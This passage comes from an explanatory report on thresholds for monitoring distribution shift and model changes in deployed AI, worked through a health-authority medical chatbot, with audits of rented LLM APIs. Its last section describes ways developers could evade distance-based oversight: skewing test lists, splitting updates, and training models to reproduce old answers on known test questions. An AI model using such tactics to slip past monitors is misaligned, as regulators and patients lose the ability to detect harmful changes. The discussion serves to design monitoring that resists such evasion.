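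When that assumption fails, a threshold on inputs offers no protection. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right. In one test, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, and the accuracy of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting the data restored accuracy to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. Reweighting could not help when the right answers changed but the inputs did not, because the inputs contained no sign of the change. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a mild change (2.5% severity) only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

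The authority could instead define the divergence over questions and right answers together, which would cover a change in medical guidance. But measuring that divergence would require the right answers, and with those the authority could count the chatbot's mistakes directly.

### Monitoring harm directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for raising an alarm only when performance has worsened by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, however far the data have moved. Their test calculates an upper confidence limit on the original error rate from labelled data at approval. After launch, it updates a lower confidence limit on the current error rate as correct answers arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit on the current rate exceeds the upper limit on the original rate by more than the tolerance.

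Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. Ordinary limits would not work here because they don't keep that guarantee under continuous checking. In a simulation, their false-alarm rate quickly exceeded the intended 10%. The only restriction on the loss is that it must be bounded, as an error rate is.

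Their experiments show that the appearance of a shift can be a poor guide to its harm. They gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently did serious harm. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A sensitive test for shift would probably have raised an alarm for all of these shifts.

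Direct monitoring needs a lot of labelled data, even before launch. With 1,000 checked answers at approval, the simplest formula for the upper limit adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured error rate, which is more than the rise that the authority might tolerate. Reducing this margin to 1 point would take about 15,000 answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter formulas that need fewer answers.

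When conditions keep changing, their basic test tracks the average error since launch, so a long good record can hide a new problem. Suppose the chatbot's error rate stays at 2.8% for a year and then jumps to 6.8% when the guidance on doses changes. If the number of questions is steady, the average takes another year to reach 4.8%. One solution is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests detects a problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another test for harmful changes, and finds that smaller rises in loss take longer to detect on average.

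### When right answers come late

The main objection to direct monitoring is the wait for correct answers, which the health authority must pay a pharmacist to supply. When the share of dose questions rises from 10% to 30%, the authority needs about 20 questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the mix has changed. It needs about 750 checked answers to reach the same odds that the error rate has risen from 2.8% to 4.4%.

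Other models can supply some of the missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to judge the unlabelled cases, then corrects that model's bias with a few true labels. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam questions, which became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. It came at step 530 when the monitor used true labels alone, and at about step 450 with a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

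The gain was useful, but most of the delay remained. The experiments also had a default limit of 25% on the chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. In one image experiment, a method that uses no true labels raised no alarm, although the other two methods did. Such methods also depend on assumptions about the model's confidence that are hard to check.

For the health authority, the two approaches work best together. While the mix of questions stays within 0.092 nats of the mix at approval, a change in the balance between symptom and dose questions cannot have raised errors to 4%, and the pharmacist can concentrate on other risks. Once the divergence passes 0.092, the authority should pay for several hundred checks to see whether errors have risen. Whatever the divergence, it also needs to check a small random sample of answers every week to catch errors that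 follow from new medical guidance. If errors jump from 2.8% to 6.8%, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 140 checked answers on average, or about three weeks at 50 answers a week.

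## Can a threshold be set by comparison with known changes?

A regulator can give a distance some meaning by comparing it with the distances that familiar changes produce. It first measures the noise floor, which is the distance between samples from an unchanged system. It then measures changes whose importance it already knows, such as an update that experts rejected, and sees where the new distance falls among them. The result is easier to discuss than a bare number, but distance has not reliably predicted performance. In one audit of rented language models, distance explained 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed, and in another audit it had almost no relation to how many tasks the models completed. The comparison works best when the known changes are of the same kind as the new one.

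### Building the scale

Suppose the health authority has a fixed list of medical questions, one kernel and a set number of answers to each question. It could take these steps:

1. Put the list to the unchanged chatbot twice, measure the MMD between the two sets of answers, and repeat this 20 times on different days.
2. Measure the MMD between the current chatbot and several versions that pharmacists have already judged.
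3. Measure the MMD between the current chatbot and the proposed update.

The first two steps might give these results:

| Comparison with the current chatbot | MMD |
|---|---|
| The same chatbot again | up to 0.02 |
| A version with a new greeting and tone | 0.05 |
| An update that pharmacists approved | 0.08 |
| A smaller model that pharmacists rejected for dosing errors | 0.15 |

A proposed update at 0.01 would be indistinguishable from no change. The authority could reasonably set its threshold at 0.08 and send an update at 0.11 to the pharmacists, because it would be a larger change than any they had approved. Outsiders can examine the reason for that threshold, which they can't do with a customary band. But the threshold depends on only three judgements, and a change below 0.08 could still be unsafe.

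Guan and Zhou took the first step in their pathology study. The quantisation experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed could supply graded changes for the second step.

### An audit of 31 rented models

Some companies rent out models whose parameters another developer has published, and can save money by storing those parameters at lower precision without telling customers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 such services from nine companies for four of Meta's Llama models, using Meta's published parameters as the reference.

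Gao and colleagues' kernel compares two answers character by character and counts the positions that match. For example, "Take 5 ml twice daily" and "Take 9 ml twice daily" match at 20 of 21 positions. Changing the second answer to "Take 5ml twice daily" shifts everything after the 5 by one place, so only 6 of 21 positions match. The kernel therefore treats a trivial formatting change as much larger than a change of dose. They chose it because it detected altered models with few samples, not because it measures harm.

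They asked every model to continue 25 excerpts from Wikipedia articles, each about 100 characters long and in one of five languages. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. For the two smaller models, they added 20 coding problems and 20 general requests, with answers of up to 250 tokens. The most expensive test cost less than a dollar.

To find the noise floor, they drew pairs of samples from the reference model 1,000 times and calculated the distance between the samples in each pair. A service failed if, in at least half of ten repeated tests, its distance was larger than chance would usually produce. To fail, it also had to differ from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of the published model, because they considered both legitimate. On one set of prompts, the full-precision model still failed against itself in 10% of tests, when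 the intended rate was 1%.

Eleven of the 31 services failed, including all four from Amazon and all four from Perplexity, an AI search company. Gao and colleagues collected more answers to measure how far these services were from the published models and, for comparison, how far 13 different language models were from one another. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was also 0.03 from the published Llama model, and two other small models were 0.04 from it. (These are squared distances; the unsquared values are 0.17 and 0.20.) Perplexity's version therefore differed from the published model about as much as another developer's model did.

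Later audits have also found deviations, using more sensitive tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question once to an API and many times to the auditor's own copy of the model. It ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers by how unexpected its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. With the same number of requests, this method detected altered models more often than the MMD test in every setting tried. On live APIs, its results agreed closely with those of other methods. However, the test statistic grows with the number of questions, so it can't be used directly as a scale for how much a model has changed.

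### Does a larger distance mean worse performance?

Gao and colleagues could check this on the coding problems, because a program can test whether each answer works. Across pairs of versions, the distance explained 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy difference (R² = 0.392). That is a moderate relationship, and it says nothing about direction, since some of the altered services scored higher than the published model. The results for Llama-3.1 8B show how much the relationship leaves out:

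| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Result of the audit on coding problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published, full precision | Reference | 67% |
| Published, half precision | Reference | 39% |
| Azure | Passed | 72% |
| Together | Passed | 66% |
| Fireworks | Failed | 68% |
| Amazon | Failed | 52% |
| Groq | Failed | 26% |
| Perplexity | Failed | 6% |

Fireworks failed the audit although its version was as accurate as the full-precision model. The half-precision version solved 28 percentage points fewer problems than the full-precision one, but the audit counted it as unchanged because it was one of the two references. The choice of references can therefore hide a serious loss before anyone sets a threshold.

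Distance can also be large when both versions perform badly. At 4-bit precision the model wrote nonsense, while Perplexity's version wrote plausible code that was wrong. Both almost always failed, so their accuracy barely differed. Gao and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers when the distance is large, especially for tasks that no program can grade.

In a newer audit, *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship. They tested seven services that rent out the same DeepSeek model, one run by DeepSeek and six by other companies. They asked each service to choose a digit in 12 situations, 50 times each, and calculated the KL divergence of its choices from the probabilities that DeepSeek's own service reported. They then subtracted the average divergence that chance alone would produce, so an unchanged service should score about zero. DeepSeek's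 own service scored −0.0007 nats, and the other six all scored well above zero.

They also gave each service the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which a model completes by typing commands into a computer.

| Service | Distance (nats) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about 0 | 54% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 52% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 37% |
| Ark | 0.16 | 60% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 43% |
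| StreamLake | 0.30 | 58% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 51% |

The correlation between distance and tasks completed was 0.08. Aliyun was by far the most distant service but completed only three fewer tasks than DeepSeek. DigitalOcean was one of the closest and completed the fewest tasks. With only seven services, a correlation would need to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, its results show that ranking services by distance could badly mislead a customer.

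Wu and colleagues also tried a second measure, based on how improbable each service's long texts were under DeepSeek's own model. Its typical value had no clear relationship with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions (correlation 0.35, p = 0.45). All seven services scored between 70% and 75%, so there was little difference in accuracy to explain.

The extreme values may be more informative. DigitalOcean had the largest, and its completion rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 14% on the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations do more harm in long tasks, where a single bad step can ruin the result. But five of the other services also completed fewer long tasks, with their average rate falling from 77% to 28%, and 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow service would explain just as well.

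### The same distance between different users

The evidence so far concerns changes to a model. For changes in what users ask, the largest test is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). It used real English-language requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024 to build 192 settings. In each setting, a model trained on one set of requests had to answer another set from a later period, a different group of users or a different region.

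They trained 81 models, starting from three small open ones. In each setting, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a second model trained on requests like the ones in the test. The loss rate is the share of comparisons the second model won.

They measured shift in several ways, including MAUVE, a similarity score that sorts texts into clusters and compares the clusters using KL divergences. Identical distributions score 1. To estimate the noise floor, they compared random samples of all the requests, which scored 0.96.

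| Difference between training and test requests | MAUVE (lower means more shift) | Perplexity measure (higher means more shift) | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.0086 | not measured |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 87% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% |

If the health authority had built its scale from shifts over time, it would have underestimated the shift between user groups. A shift over time with a MAUVE of 0.54 had a loss rate of 44%, so the authority would have expected the shift between user groups, at 0.61, to be milder, but the loss rate there was twice as high. Requests from Tokyo and California also had a MAUVE of 0.54, but the model trained on requests from Tokyo lost 77% of the comparisons.

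The perplexity measure did even worse. It put the shift between user groups below the noise floor, so a regulator using it would have concluded that nothing had changed. (The published values must have been rescaled, since perplexity cannot be below 1.)

The study's design probably exaggerates the contrast. In the time-based settings, the rival model's training data covered every month up to the test, including the first model's training months. In the other settings, the two models were trained on entirely different groups or regions. Seegmiller and Preum also trained no models on random samples, so the loss rates have no noise floor. But within the time-based settings, shift and losses both tended to grow as the gap lengthened. A scale built from one kind of change can therefore work fairly well for further changes of that kind, even if it fails for another.

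### Measuring movement against training noise

One refinement changes the unit. If a developer trains the same model twice with different seeds, the random numbers that settle matters such as the order of the training examples, the two copies will behave slightly differently. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, use this variation as the unit of change. They track eight behaviours, such as the length of answers and how often the model refuses harmless requests. For each behaviour they divide the movement from the reference by its standard deviation across seeds, σ, and then combine the results:

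$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(w_j\,\frac{b_j - b_j^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here b is the level of a behaviour and w is a weight that can give safety more importance. If the chatbot's rate of telling people to see a doctor normally varies by 2 percentage points between training runs, a rise of 6 points counts as 3 units. Using these units puts refusal rates and word counts on one scale and accounts for variation between training runs, which repeated sampling from a single model would miss.

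Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on examples chosen in different ways and compared the results with random selection. Choosing the examples that a judge rated highest gave a total of 0.36, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 81% to 85%. Choosing those that the model predicted least well gave a similar total, 0.42, but refusals fell from 81% to 77%. A threshold on the total would therefore not show whether a model had become more cautious or more compliant.

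The totals are also hard to take literally. If all the weights were 1, a total of 0.36 would mean that the behaviour had moved by about a third of a standard deviation, which is well within ordinary noise. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.6% to 14.4%. For a rise that large to be consistent with the total, the refusal rate would have to vary by at least 13 points between identical training runs. Smaller weights would explain the totals, but Zeng and colleagues do not state the weights, and they rely on how the totals rank the methods rather than on the values themselves.

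They also used only three seeds. With so few, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. More seeds would narrow that range, but each one requires another training run, which is affordable for fine-tuning but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch.

A regulator who sets a threshold in units of run-to-run variation also gives less consistent developers a larger allowance. A 6-point rise counts as 3 units for a developer whose training runs vary by 2 points but as 1 unit for a developer whose runs vary by 6, although the patients see the same change.

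### Choosing a cut-off from labelled cases

The other refinement is to have people judge examples and then choose the cut-off that best matches their judgements. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it in *DART* to find explanations that had become more harmful after training. They were teaching models to recognise when a question requires attention to real differences between groups, such as different disease rates. The models' decisions improved, but some of their explanations began to include stereotypes.

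Pan and colleagues scored each explanation with a toxicity classifier before and after training, and had to decide how large a rise should count. They tried different cut-offs on 400 pairs that people had labelled and chose a rise of 0.01. At that cut-off, 72% of the flagged pairs were truly worse, and the method caught 81% of all the worse pairs. Another language model then checked each flagged case and graded its severity. In the main experiment, this process found 435 cases among 1,624 prompts.

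The cut-off has a clear justification, because anyone can look at the labelled pairs and count the mistakes. But it depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Pan and colleagues maximised the F1 score, which for this purpose gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Suppose pharmacists compare 400 pairs of old and new answers from the chatbot and find that 100 have become worse. At the rates above, the cut-off would find 81 of them, miss 19 and raise about 32 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.76. A lower cut-off might find 95, miss 5 and raise 150 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55. If missing a dangerous answer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the first cut-off's errors are as bad as 412 false alarms and the second's are as bad as 250, so the authority should choose the second despite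 its lower F1.

A cut-off also needs checking against the scores it will apply to. Pan and colleagues report that 119 cases remained after they retrained the model to repair the harmful explanations. They also report that 95% of the repaired model's explanations scored below about 0.0001. If both figures describe the same prompts, at most 81 explanations could have risen by 0.01, which is fewer than the 119 reported. An authority that copied the cut-off without seeing the scores could flag almost nothing.

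This method uses labels for single answers, and people can judge hundreds of those. A threshold on MMD or KL divergence applies to a whole update, so choosing the threshold in the same way would require dozens of updates that experts had already judged. Few regulators will have that many for one product. It would be more practical to use labels to decide when an individual answer has become worse, then limit the share of such answers.

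### When the scale stops working

A scale built with one kernel and one set of prompts does not apply to a different kernel or set of prompts. When Gao and colleagues stored Llama-3 8B at 8-bit precision, their test detected the change every time with French prompts but only 11% of the time with English ones. With prompts in all five languages, the test detected 4-bit storage 93% of the time, but this fell to 5% with a kernel that counts only identical answers as similar.

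The length of the answers also affects the distance, because the character kernel pads short answers with blanks up to a fixed maximum, and blanks always match. If every answer is 250 characters long and the squared distance over those characters is 0.12, setting the maximum at 1,000 characters lowers it to 0.03. The method of averaging can also change the result. Gao and colleagues describe their distance as an average over prompts, but their formula for estimating it also includes pairs of answers to different prompts, which score zero. With 25 prompts, a squared distance of 0.03 by the first method is 0.0012 by the second. A regulator that changes any of these settings has to measure all the known changes again.

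Someone must also decide which known change counts as serious. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a memorable comparison for a customer who paid for Llama, but it was a capable model, so a service that far from Llama is not necessarily worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit meant to catch companies that substitute cheaper models for profit. The audit leaves out changes to temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, because they bring the company no extra profit, though they may affect quality. Gao and colleagues' test detected temperature changes almost every time. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose. The health authority aims to protect patients, so it should build its scale from changes that pharmacists have judged, whatever the companies' motives.

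The hardest problem is that the next change may be unlike any on the scale. Suppose that for one question the old chatbot answers "child: 5 ml" half the time and "adult: 9 ml" the other half. After an update it answers "child: 9 ml" and "adult: 5 ml", equally often. Each character still appears at each position as often as before, so the distance under Gao and colleagues' kernel is exactly zero. Yet every dose is now wrong, and a pharmacist would notice after reading two or three of the new answers. Comparison with past changes would not help the authority place this update on the scale, because the measure cannot detect it.

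## What must a rule fix besides the number?

A rule must also fix the reference distribution, the data to compare with it and the way to estimate the distance. These choices determine whether a given threshold is strict or has no effect. For example, the chatbot's latest month of questions is 0.58 nats from one plausible reference and 0.006 from another. The rule also needs a fixed baseline, because ten updates that each move a system 0.045 nats can leave it 4.5 nats from where it started. The threshold should depend on how expensive a review is and how serious a missed harm would be. Because developers can adapt to a known measure, a regulator should publish the method but keep the test questions secret.

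### The choice of reference

Suppose 30% of last month's questions to the chatbot were about doses. The health authority could compare that month with several earlier sets of questions:

| Reference | Share of dose questions | KL divergence of last month (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train the model | 2% | 0.58 |
| Questions used for approval | 10% | 0.154 |
| First month of public use | 15% | 0.072 |
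| The month before last | 25% | 0.006 |

With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the first two references trigger a review and the other two do not. The approval questions are the best reference because the authority's evidence of safety comes from them. Developers choose training data to teach a model, so the mix of topics in that data may never have resembled real use. A comparison with the previous month can reveal a sudden change but will miss a slow one.

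Someone also has to keep the reference. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of a working group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. They note that regulators usually leave continuous monitoring of devices to manufacturers and rely on audits and reporting duties. But if a manufacturer holds the only copy of the reference, it could lose or replace the file, and nobody could then check its figures.

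The authority could therefore take a sealed copy of the questions at approval. If they are too private to hand over, it could instead keep a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. To compare answers, it would also need to keep the old model, or at least its answers and their probabilities, because the developer may delete the model after replacing it.

Some systems have no stable old version to keep. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can change their behaviour as they accumulate memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. A threshold would not solve this, because without saved snapshots there is no earlier version to measure the distance from.

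### What to sample and how to estimate it

The measurement period matters as much as the reference. If dose questions rise to 30% for one week and stay at 10% for the other 51, the KL divergence is 0.154 nats for that week but 0.00008 nats for the year.

The authority must also decide whether to examine characteristics separately or together. Suppose half of the dose questions at approval were about children and half were about aspirin, which doctors generally avoid giving to children. The two characteristics were unrelated, so a quarter of the questions were about aspirin for children. Later, every question about a child is about aspirin, and no other question is. Both shares are still 50%, so each characteristic has a divergence of zero when examined separately, but the two together have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

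Experiments have found the same weakness. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed how one variable depended on another and monitored each variable separately. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of KL divergence, stayed far below its alert level of 0.1 while the model's precision fell substantially. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used five families of data streams in which only the relationship between inputs and correct answers changed. In four of the five, KL divergence, PSI and similar checks on single variables detected none of the changes. Kernel tests on inputs and correct answers together detected all of them, but these tests require the correct answers.

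The estimator can also change the result. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* describes the common mistake of treating PSI's reference shares as exact when they come from a sample. With five categories and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32%. A rule should therefore specify the formula and the minimum size of both samples.

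### Ten small updates

Suppose a developer updates a system ten times, and each update moves a normally distributed output by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. Each new version has a KL divergence of 0.3²/2, or 0.045 nats, from the one before it, so no update reaches a threshold of 0.05 nats. Together the updates move the output by 3 standard deviations, so the last version has a divergence of 3²/2, or 4.5 nats, from the first, which is ten times the sum of the individual divergences.

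This can happen because KL divergence breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, work out how badly it can fail for normal distributions. If two small steps have divergences of ε₁ and ε₂, the total can reach approximately

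$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}$$

Two steps of 0.045 nats can therefore produce a total divergence of about 0.18 nats. Their exact formula gives a slightly higher maximum of 0.21, reached when only the variance changes. If the later version is the first argument of the divergence, an update that raises the variance by 49% has a divergence of 0.045 nats. After ten such updates in a row, the divergence from the original version is about 24 nats.

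MMD obeys the triangle inequality because a kernel turns each distribution into a single point, and MMD is the distance between two such points (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022, *Context-Aware Drift Detection*). At a bandwidth of one standard deviation, each of the ten moves has an MMD of 0.13, and the MMD from first to last is 0.95, which is less than the ten moves' sum of 1.31. The guarantee is weak, however, because any two normal distributions with this spread are at most 1.07 apart at that bandwidth. Squared MMD does not obey the inequality. The ten squared distances add up to 0.17, but the squared distance from first to last is 0.90.

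A limit on each update is therefore not enough under either measure, and the rule should also limit the distance from the approved version. (The L1 distance between capability profiles adds up more simply, but it too needs a fixed starting point.)

Drug regulators call a version of this problem bio-creep, in which each new product is slightly worse than the one it was tested against. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study it for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They count an update as acceptable if it is better on at least one measure of performance and worse by no more than a set margin on any other. A policy they call Reset compares each update with the latest approved version. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates could each find slightly more of the patients who are ill while wrongly flagging another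 1% of those who are healthy, so the device would end up wrongly flagging an extra 10% of healthy patients.

Their Baseline policy prevents this by comparing every update with the first approved version. But if an early update greatly improves the device, later ones can lose the whole improvement and still pass. Neither policy limits the errors that accumulate over many tests. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, provided the tests are independent.

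In simulations, performance regularly decayed under policies that didn't limit such errors. Two policies that limited them controlled the decay and still approved most of the useful updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that this kind of protection assumes the patient population never changes.

The health authority could compare each update with both the approved version and the latest one, and move the baseline only after a full review. In an illustration by Rotalinti and colleagues, every intervention resets drift to zero. Resetting makes sense if the intervention produces new evidence of safety. If retraining alone were enough, a developer could keep resetting drift to zero without that evidence.

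### Changes the rule permits

Some shifts are expected. If questions about coughs rise from 10% to 30% every winter, the KL divergence will reach 0.154 nats each time, and any threshold below that will set off an alarm that gives the authority no new information. Raising the threshold would stop these alarms but would also hide other changes of the same size.

Cobb and Van Looveren instead let the operator declare in advance which factors may change, called the context. Their method calculates a squared MMD between earlier and later data with similar contexts, then averages the results over the contexts that occur in the later data. To find the p-value, it reshuffles the labels "earlier" and "later" in a way that preserves their relationship with context. Ordinary tests gave far too many false alarms after even a slight narrowing of context, while this method kept its false alarm rate at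 the intended level.

For the chatbot, suppose the authority declares the type of question as context. When dose questions rise from 10% to 30%, the ordinary MMD is 0.283, but the context-aware distance is zero if the questions within each type stay the same. Suppose the share of dose questions about small children also rises, from 20% to 40%. With a same-or-different kernel, the squared MMD within dose questions is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Dose questions make up 30% of the later data, so the average squared MMD across question types is 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, all of it from the change the authority did not permit.

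Declaring a context can also make a test more sensitive. In an experiment with six groups of images, the context was the group a model assigned to each image. When the contents of only one or two groups had changed, the context-aware test detected the change more readily than ordinary MMD did.

But an authority that permits a change is judging it harmless. The increase in dose questions raised the chatbot's error rate from 2.8% to 4.4%, so the authority should limit how large an increase it permits. The method also needs earlier examples of every later context. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography scanners that tripled the number of women an AI system flagged for recall, although nobody had changed the AI. A hospital that had declared the software version as context would have had no earlier images from the new version to compare.

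Later methods are meant to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in inputs, raises an alarm when a shift may do harm, and indicates whether the inputs or the right answers have changed. *What Changed?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In one set of runs, it had no false alarms or missed changes and identified the type of each change correctly, but with a delay of 500 to 1,650 samples.

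For a new version of the chatbot, the authority can avoid the problem of changing questions by using shadow deployment, in which the new model receives every question that the current one does, but users see only the current model's answers. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) develops a kernel test for such pairs of answers. The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and the bets are fair if the models answer alike, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. The authority can therefore check the total after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Reaching 20 shows that the models differ, but not whether the difference matters.

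### The cost of errors

Whether a difference justifies a review depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a review costs €50,000 and a missed harmful change costs €5 million. If a review always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{harm}) > \frac{50{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

If reviews catch only 80% of harmful changes, the figure rises to 1.25%. To turn this probability into a distance, the authority needs to know how often past changes of each size did harm. Suppose it has these records from many similar chatbots:

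| KL divergence from the approved version (nats) | Past updates | Harmful updates | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Above 0.1 | 100 | 9 | 9% |

These figures support a threshold of 0.05 nats, but not firmly. The middle band had 4 harmful updates in 200, so the true share of harmful updates there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk in a band is below 1%, the authority would need about 300 updates in that band, none of them harmful. A chatbot updated monthly would take 25 years to produce that many, so regulators would have to pool records across products.

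*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) considers a related arrangement, in which the outcomes of earlier drift checks inform later ones. The records from those checks show whether drift occurred, but a regulator would also need to know whether it did harm. If the regulator reviews only updates above the threshold, it will never learn how often updates below it are harmful, so it should also review a few of those at random.

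If an alarm only leads to a check, a system whose failures are serious should have more alarms. The usual advice on significance levels can have the opposite effect. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* gives 5% as the default level and 1% for critical environments. With ten categories and 1,000 cases in each sample, moving from 5% to 1% raises the PSI that triggers an alarm from 0.034 to 0.043, so the critical system would have the less sensitive monitor.

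### Graded responses

With a single threshold, the authority must choose one response for every alarm. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend separate warning and action thresholds, with responses that depend on the speed, size, cause and likely effects of a drift. A slow, small drift in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and planned recalibration, while a sudden, large one in a tool that decides which patients are urgent might justify suspension. They also note that drift has no universal unit, and that its size could mean the fall in accuracy or the number of patients whose treatment would change.

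For the chatbot, a graded rule might look like this:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Any detectable change to the model | The developer records it in a public log |
| Dose questions reach 20% (0.044 nats) | The developer tells the authority and samples more often |
| Dose questions reach 25% (0.092 nats) | A pharmacist checks several hundred answers |
| Checks show an error rate above 4% | The developer suspends advice on doses until it fixes the problem |

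The cheap responses depend on distance, but suspension depends on measured errors, because a distance shows only that harm is possible.

Users need some of this information too. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss updates that change a system's answer to the same input when users cannot tell why. A doctor who has learned when to trust a tool may then trust it in the wrong cases. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for telling users about changes too small to need a new assessment, because notices about every update would overwhelm people. The public log would still list every change for researchers who need to reproduce results.

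### When developers know the measure

Developers have a financial incentive to stay below a threshold in ways that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such avoidance under the Act, because the Act was still new, but they give examples from other industries. Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules.

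A developer could respond to a distance threshold in similar ways. Suppose a new model's answers to dose questions diverge from the old model's by 1 nat, and its other answers are unchanged. If dose questions make up 10% of the test list, the average divergence is 0.1 nats per answer. A developer who chooses the list could include only 1% dose questions, which would lower the average to 0.01 nats. A developer could also stay under the threshold by splitting one large update into ten small ones, if the rule compared each version only with the previous one.

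Tuning to the measure is harder to prevent. A developer with the list of test questions could train the new model to repeat the old model's answers, so the measured distance would be close to zero even if its answers to other questions had changed. Perplexity can be gamed in the same way. The authority could make this much harder by drawing fresh questions from the logs for each test and keeping them secret until it ends. It should also set the share of each type of question itself and report the distance for dose questions separately.

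### Published thresholds and discretion

A regulator could instead publish no threshold and decide each case on its merits. Developers would then have no published limit to stay just below, and the regulator could respond to a small but dangerous change. Rotalinti and colleagues see value in flexible, principle-based regulation and expect thresholds to need revision as the consequences of drift become clearer.

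Discretion also has drawbacks. A small company could not tell whether an update would need a €50,000 review, and might put off a useful safety fix to avoid the risk. A regulator could treat two similar companies differently, or ignore a large shift under political or commercial pressure without having to explain why. Developers can also plan around a predictable official, though less precisely than around a number.

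For the chatbot, a published threshold is better as a minimum duty to review than as a safe harbour (a level below which no review is possible). The authority would publish the measure, the reference, the sample size and the required response, and crossing the threshold would always lead to at least a check of the chatbot's answers. The authority could also order a review below the threshold if it gave written reasons, such as a pharmacist's report of a wrong dose. Developers would then know when a review was certain, but could not rely on a low score to avoid one.
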